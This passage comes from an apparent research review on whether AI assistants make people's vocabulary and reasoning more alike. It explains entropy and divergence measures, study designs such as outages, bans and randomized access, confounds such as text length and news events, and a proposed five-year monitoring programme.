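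There is better evidence that models reason narrowly than that their users do. Sourati and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o took four times as long to learn the exceptions to a rule when it reasoned step by step. This is a weakness of one model's method, and nobody has shown that users copy it. To support their claim that groups whose members reason differently outperform groups of the most able individuals, they cite a mathematical model of problem solving, not a study of human teams.

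Similar answers are weak evidence of similar reasoning. Two students might hand in nearly identical essays in favour of a four-day week, even though one worked through the evidence and asked AI to polish the result while the other pasted in the AI's first reply. In Dong and Yakura's study, participants kept their different metaphors even as their explanations became more uniform.

Few of the experiments measured reasoning separately from writing. Su and colleagues did so by asking participants, after they had finished their essays, to judge eight short passages without AI. Four of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it did not support, and participants recognized only about half of these as flawed. People who had to state a position first judged the passages faster than those who had used the ordinary chatbot. The planned comparisons left out people who wrote without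 AI, so they don't show whether using a chatbot weakened anyone's reasoning.

That test, like Zhi and colleagues' test of critical thinking, measured how well people reasoned, not how many different ways of reasoning they used. A better test would look for differences like one that Sourati and colleagues describe. Children of the Menominee, a Native American people, often group animals that live together or depend on each other, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category. To show that AI narrows reasoning, researchers would have to find that such differences shrink among people who use an assistant for months, even when they sort the animals without it.

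## How homogenization by AI assistants could be detected

Most evidence on AI and language comes from counting particular words, which measures how much people have adopted those words. Detecting homogenization requires a measure of how much people differ from one another, and a comparison that separates the effect of AI assistants from other changes in the same years.

### Variety among words

Shannon entropy, the measure that Tichý applied to spelling, can also show how varied people's choice of words is. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits (p is again each variant's share of uses):

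H = −Σ p log₂ p

Two equally common variants score 1 bit, and four score 2 bits.

When people take up a word that ChatGPT favours, their vocabulary can become slightly more varied, as measured by entropy. Suppose "explore" has 60% of uses, "examine" 39% and "delve" 1%, which gives an entropy of about 1.04 bits. If "delve" then gains 44%, as it did in science and technology podcasts, and replaces only "examine", the shares become 60%, 38.56% and 1.44%, and entropy rises to about 1.06 bits.

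If "delve" kept replacing "examine", entropy would keep rising until each word had 20% of uses, and would fall below its original level only after "delve" passed 39%. A rare word can therefore spread for a long time before it makes vocabulary less varied.

The result is different when the word that spreads is already the more common one. If two variants go from 60% and 40% to 75% and 25%, entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.81 bits. This is easier to express as the effective number of variants, 2 to the power H, which is the number of equally common variants that would have the same entropy. It falls from 1.96 to 1.75.

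### Differences between people

The entropy of everyone's text combined does not show whether people differ from one another. In the earlier example of two writers, an assistant moved their use of "explore" from 80% and 20% to 65% and 35%. "Explore" makes up half of their combined uses both before and after, so the combined entropy stays at 1 bit even though the writers have become more alike.

Thejaswi and colleagues measure such differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over all pairs of people. If p and q are two people's shares of each variant, it can be written as:

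JS(p, q) = H((p + q) / 2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

This is the entropy of the pair's combined use minus the average of their separate entropies. It is 0 if they use the variants in the same proportions, and 1 bit if they share no variants.

| Bits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average variety within each writer's text | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Difference between the writers | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Variety of both writers' text combined | 1.00 | 1.00 |

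Each writer now varies the wording more, but the difference between writers has fallen by about three-quarters. A study that reported only the first or last row would not show the homogenization.

Small samples exaggerate differences between people. If two people each choose "explore" over another word half the time, and a researcher records one choice from each, there is a 50% chance that they will look like complete opposites. Researchers should therefore take the same amount of text from each person in every period, and enough to capture many choices.

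### Differences between groups

Groups such as nationalities can also become more alike while the people within each group remain varied. One test is whether a program can still tell which group a writer belongs to. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (Utami and Sasano, 2026) trained two language models to guess authors' native language from the abstracts of their papers, and tested the models on eight groups, counting British and American English separately, across three periods (up to 2015, 2016–2022 and 2023–2025).

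One model's accuracy fell from 72.8% in the first period to 63.3% in the last, and the other's from 71.8% to 59.0%. Guessing would give 12.5%. Most of the fall came before 2023, perhaps because fluent machine translation became available in 2016. The later fall was not statistically significant, but with 400 abstracts per period the test could easily have missed a drop of several points. When Utami and Sasano had recent AI models rewrite the abstracts, accuracy dropped further than it had between the first and last periods.

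European authors' use of articles such as "the" fell sharply in the last period, toward the lower level previously typical of East Asian authors, which means not every group was moving toward native English. A study that measured only distance from American English could miss this kind of convergence, so researchers should compare every group with every other.

### Designs that could show cause

Even a well-measured fall in differences could have many causes. Five kinds of comparison could help show whether AI assistants are responsible.

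| Design | What researchers compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy and light users | The same people's language over months or years | People who choose to use AI heavily may differ from the start |
| Model updates | Language before and after a model's favoured words change | Publicity about AI words can coincide with an update |
| Outages and bans | Language with and without access | Access usually returns before habits can change |
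| Staggered adoption | Schools or firms that adopt AI earlier and later | Early adopters may be changing in other ways |
| Randomized access | People assigned to use AI or not, then tested without it | Experiments are usually small and short, and the control group may use AI anyway |

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Frequent users wrote more complex messages than occasional users, but they had done so from their earliest conversations. Individuals' messages became only 6–10% more complex. Compared with these changes within individuals, changes in the whole population of users were about three times as large, because new users differed from earlier ones, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large.

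Researchers who compare heavy and light users only once could mistake existing differences for effects of AI. Following the same people over time avoids most of this problem, though heavy users may still change for other reasons, such as a new job. Hicke and Tomlinson studied messages to an assistant, so their results don't show whether anyone's unassisted language changed.

**Model updates.** If people learn words from a model, their use of those words should change after an update changes the model's use of them. Han would count it as evidence against this account if people's usage consistently changed first. The podcast study recorded both people's usage and the models', but it could not separate the effect of the models dropping "delve" from the effect of public ridicule of the word. Researchers could reduce this problem by tracking many words that nobody has ridiculed, including some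 the new model uses more and some it uses less. They could also compare the assistant's users with users of a rival assistant that did not change.

The first years of ChatGPT were unusually good for such a study because, as Yakura and colleagues point out, millions of people used a single dominant model with very distinctive preferences for about 18 months. People now use several assistants, whose makers update them often, so the effect of any one update is harder to trace. Studying an update also shows only whether people adopt the model's words. To test for homogenization, researchers need to know whether the new model's output is more or less varied than the old one's, and whether differences between its users then grow or shrink accordingly.

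**Outages and bans.** Several researchers have used interruptions to ChatGPT to study outcomes other than language. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) uses them to estimate how relying on ChatGPT's solutions affects students' learning. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* compares small investors' trades during 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 with trades at the same times on the previous five trading days.

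ChatGPT outages could show how much of the similarity in current writing comes directly from assistants, though they are too short to show whether people lose a habit. If forum answers become more varied within an hour of an outage starting, and uniform again when service returns, assistants are probably supplying much of the wording. If people had adopted the uniform style themselves, their answers should hardly change.

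But people who rely on AI may wait for it to come back. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, includes a study of people who release automated cryptocurrency trading programs. The number releasing a new program fell to 67% of its usual level on the day of an eight-hour disruption, then reached 123% three days later. If writers also postpone their work, text written during an outage will come disproportionately from people who never needed AI, and it may be more varied for that reason. AI outages also sometimes coincide with cloud service failures, though allowing for these did not change the result for the trading programs.

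National bans last longer. On March 31, 2023, the Italian government banned ChatGPT over data privacy, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. The same method could be used to compare how varied their writing was. But *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) finds that Italian users' output fell only briefly, because many found ways around the block, so the ban shows little about how people write without AI.

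**Staggered adoption.** *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) describes a website that offered an AI writing tool in some countries and not others. After the tool arrived, the average similarity between petitions rose by about 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, relative to countries without it. People could use the tool to write these petitions, so the result does not show that they wrote differently on their own. Changes in the petitions' length may also have affected the similarity measure, a problem discussed below.

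Schools would be better places to test internalization, because teachers already collect supervised work. If an education authority could not supply AI assistants to every school at once, it could choose the order by lottery. Early and late schools should then differ only by chance, whereas schools that volunteer first may have more ambitious teachers or richer pupils. Pupils in the late schools could still use chatbots at home, so researchers would need to record that use too.

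**Randomized access.** The closest experiment so far is a small one reported in *When ChatGPT is gone*. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned students to use ChatGPT or work without it. At the start, the average similarity of answers was 0.35 in one group and 0.36 in the other. A month later, when both groups listed uses for a sponge without AI, it was 0.39 among the students who had used ChatGPT and 0.33 among the others. The later figures come from a single task, so they are weak evidence of a lasting habit.

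Combining experiments helps with the problem of size. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 19 studies of creative work and found that AI use made people's work slightly more alike. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a typical AI user's work would be more like other people's than about 63% of unaided work is. Only a few of these studies provide evidence that the effect persists after people stop using AI, and Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, describes that evidence as tentative.

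Control groups that do not use AI are also becoming hard to find. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a detector flagged 6.6% of the control group's text as AI-written. Some students may have used AI against the rules, and others may write in a similar style. If the control group has already adopted some features of AI writing, the experiment will underestimate AI's effect.

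### Measuring variety in reasoning

Han recommends supporting any claim that people have come to think alike with separate measures of judgement, memory or reasoning. These measures should come from supervised work done without AI, because otherwise the assistant may have done the reasoning.

Solution methods are the easiest to count. A teacher could ask how many handshakes take place if ten people each shake hands once with each of the others. Some pupils will list the pairs, some will draw a diagram, some will add 9 + 8 + 7 and so on, and others will multiply 10 by 9 and halve the result. If 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of pupils use these methods, the effective number of methods is 3.6. If the shares later become 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%, the effective number falls to 2.3, even if every pupil still gets the right answer.

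Such a fall need not be bad, because pupils may have learned a better method. Researchers should therefore also record accuracy and give pupils a second problem on which the popular method works poorly. If pupils can still switch methods, they have kept more flexibility than their work on the first problem suggests.

Researchers could test whether people's arguments are becoming more alike by asking them for their reasons for or against a policy and comparing the lists. If one person mentions cost, health and fairness, and another mentions cost, health and the environment, they share two of the four reasons they give between them, so their overlap is 0.5. The average overlap would rise if people came to rely on the same arguments, whether or not they reached the same conclusion.

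Analogies need more careful counting rules. Schaeffer and colleagues classified what AI models compared time to in 750 answers. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, yet the effective number of comparisons was 6.23, largely because some answers listed several metaphors. Among answers that gave one metaphor, it was only 1.86. A study of people could have the same problem if some participants list every analogy they can think of, so it should ask each participant for one analogy and report the share who give the most popular one.

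People also have to classify the answers consistently. When Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge whether a chatbot had completed a user's task, the two judges agreed only 62% of the time. Judging whether two arguments make the same point can be at least as hard. At least two people should classify each answer without knowing who wrote it, when, or how much AI the writer used. A language model could help, but it might put unfamiliar arguments into common categories, which would make people seem more alike than they are.

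### False alarms

**Changes in length.** Many studies measure similarity with embeddings, which can reflect a text's length as well as its content. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined 6.06 million comments from two political forums on Reddit. Liu had concluded in an earlier study that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' changed far less.

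The conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stayed about that length. The embedding model Liu used gives shorter comments lower similarity scores, so the scores fell until 2022 and then levelled off. Because the statistical analysis extrapolated the earlier fall, the levelling off was counted as homogenization.

To test the effect of comment length, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length from any group or month. These substitutes reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. On two technical question-and-answer sites, answers grew longer after ChatGPT's release, and the added length alone accounted for an apparent rise in similarity.

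Researchers could run the same replacement test on other studies with little extra computation, because it reuses embeddings they have already calculated. They should also compare only texts of similar length. Liu and Shu examined 12 studies of change over time and could not confirm that any had adjusted its similarity scores for length. Those findings may still be correct. Doshi and Hauser's finding that AI ideas made stories more alike held with all three embedding models that Liu and Shu tried, partly because random assignment had made the groups comparable.

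People sound more alike when they are all discussing the same news. Liu and Shu looked at 30 American political events and found that comments became more similar in the week of the event and the week after. The effect was gone by the sixth week. The largest jump on the liberal forum came in the week of October 7, 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel. Researchers who only compared the years before and after ChatGPT could wrongly attribute such jumps to AI. Asking everyone the same questions in every round of a study would avoid most of this problem.

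New transcription software can make a word seem more or less common in speech when only the transcripts have changed, as probably happened with "um" on YouTube. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the audio and transcribing all of it again whenever they change software. Speakers may also be reading scripts that AI wrote, so their answers to unexpected questions are better evidence of how they speak than prepared talks are.

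The recordings can also include different people over time, so a forum can become more uniform without any of its members changing how they write. On the conservative forum, newcomers wrote 73% of the comments after December 2022.

**Earlier trends.** Researchers need several years of data from before ChatGPT's release to tell whether a convergence happened before it. After correcting for length, Liu and Shu found that conservatives and liberals on the conservative forum became much more alike between 2019 and 2022, and that the convergence then stopped. Comparing the average difference between the two groups before and after the release would show a large fall, even though all of it happened before the release.

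Researchers also need to check how often their method finds an effect where there is none. When Liu and Shu simulated forums in which nothing changed, their test still gave a significant result 10–15% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

A finding that people adapt to chatbots is hard to interpret without a measure of how much they adapt to other people. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) made this comparison using real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. People moved toward ChatGPT's style about as much as they do toward another person's, while ChatGPT moved toward theirs much more. Without the human comparison, readers might have concluded that chatbots influence their users unusually strongly. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection that Hicke and Tomlinson found to over-represent frequent, skilled users, so the result may not hold for typical users.

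### Why famous words are a poor guide

Once people know that a word is typical of AI, how often they use it no longer shows how much AI influences them. A student may delete "delve" from an essay but keep the chatbot's sentence structure and order of argument. "Delve" would then appear less often in student essays, but the essay would still be close to what other students' chatbots had written.

Avoiding a word can even make people more alike. In the three-word example, suppose everyone replaces "delve" with "examine" to avoid sounding like AI. The shares become 60% and 40%, and entropy falls from 1.04 to 0.97 bits, which means vocabulary is less varied.

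Researchers should instead choose a large set of alternative wordings before looking at which ones current models favour. The set should include ordinary pairs such as "begin" and "start", and choices of grammar that few people notice, such as "the roof of the house" and "the house's roof". They could keep the set private until they finish collecting data, as the Glasgow team did with its whole project. A separate list of words that models favour would still be useful for measuring uptake.

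### A minimum monitoring programme

A useful programme would follow a random sample of about 2,000 adults for five years, including people who never use AI. If the Pew figures still hold, an American sample would contain about 500 daily chatbot users and 1,000 non-users. If scores on a single trait, such as average sentence length, follow a bell curve, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in variance between these two groups. With 30 people in each group, one variance would have to be about two-thirds smaller than the other to give the same chance of detection. The programme should recruit extra people to allow for dropouts.

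Twice a year, each person would talk with a friend for half an hour, with phones put away and no researcher in the room. Each would also write a short supervised piece by hand and solve one problem that has several good methods. Participants who agreed could share logs of their AI use, which are more reliable than memory. Every month, the researchers would give the main assistants the same requests many times to learn which forms each version used most often and how varied its answers were.

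Heavy users may differ from non-users in ways the programme does not record, so it should include an experiment. Researchers would offer a random half of the non-users a free subscription and regular lessons. Some would decline, and some in the other half would start using AI on their own, which would make any effect harder to detect. But comparing everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not would avoid the bias from people choosing their own group.

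Before the first recording, the researchers should publish:

- the main measure, which should be the average difference between people in unassisted speech, with reasoning reported separately;
- the rules for choosing words, classifying answers and matching the length of texts;
- the smallest fall that would matter, such as 20%;
- how they will treat dropouts, and the date of the main analysis.

They could keep the word list itself sealed with an outside body until the end.

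Some results would be ambiguous. If differences shrank equally among users and non-users, AI vocabulary might have spread second-hand, or schooling or migration might have affected everyone. The monthly samples would help distinguish these explanations, because second-hand spread should favour the forms that models used most and should appear among users first. If only AI-assisted writing became more alike, the assistants would be making texts more uniform without making the people who use them more alike.

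The clearest evidence against homogenization would be that differences among regular users remain as large as they were at the start, relative to the differences among non-users. The experiment should show the same result, and the margin of error should exclude a fall of 20% or more, because a small study can miss a real effect. This evidence would still count against homogenization if several words typical of the models had spread to everyone in the sample.
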